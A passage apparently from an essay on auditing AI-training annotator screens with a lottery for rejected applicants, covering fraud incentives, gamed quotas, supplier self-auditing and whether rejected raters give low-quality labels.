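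Applicants and suppliers might also try to cheat. If a lottery gives some rejected applicants paid work, someone could submit hundreds of fake applications. With 313 places paying $200 each and 9,600 rejected applicants, each fake application would be worth about $6.50 on average. Checking identities before the lottery would remove most of the incentive. Quotas are easier to exploit, because applicants can claim to belong to whichever group the supplier is short of. A supplier could cheat on its own audit by choosing questions on which it expects no difference, so the developer that buys the data should choose the questions and run the lottery.

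The objection about quality is harder to answer. Some people fail a screen because they would do bad work, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish whether ratings express real preferences before deciding how to combine them. A method that keeps every label also keeps spam and guesses. The audit's indisputable items help because the supplier can compare the values of accepted and rejected applicants who got those items right. The supplier can also keep the audit data out of its product until it has checked their quality. If the rejected applicants turn out to be careless, the supplier will have confirmed that its screen works, and it might reasonably leave the screen unchanged for work such as checking drug doses.
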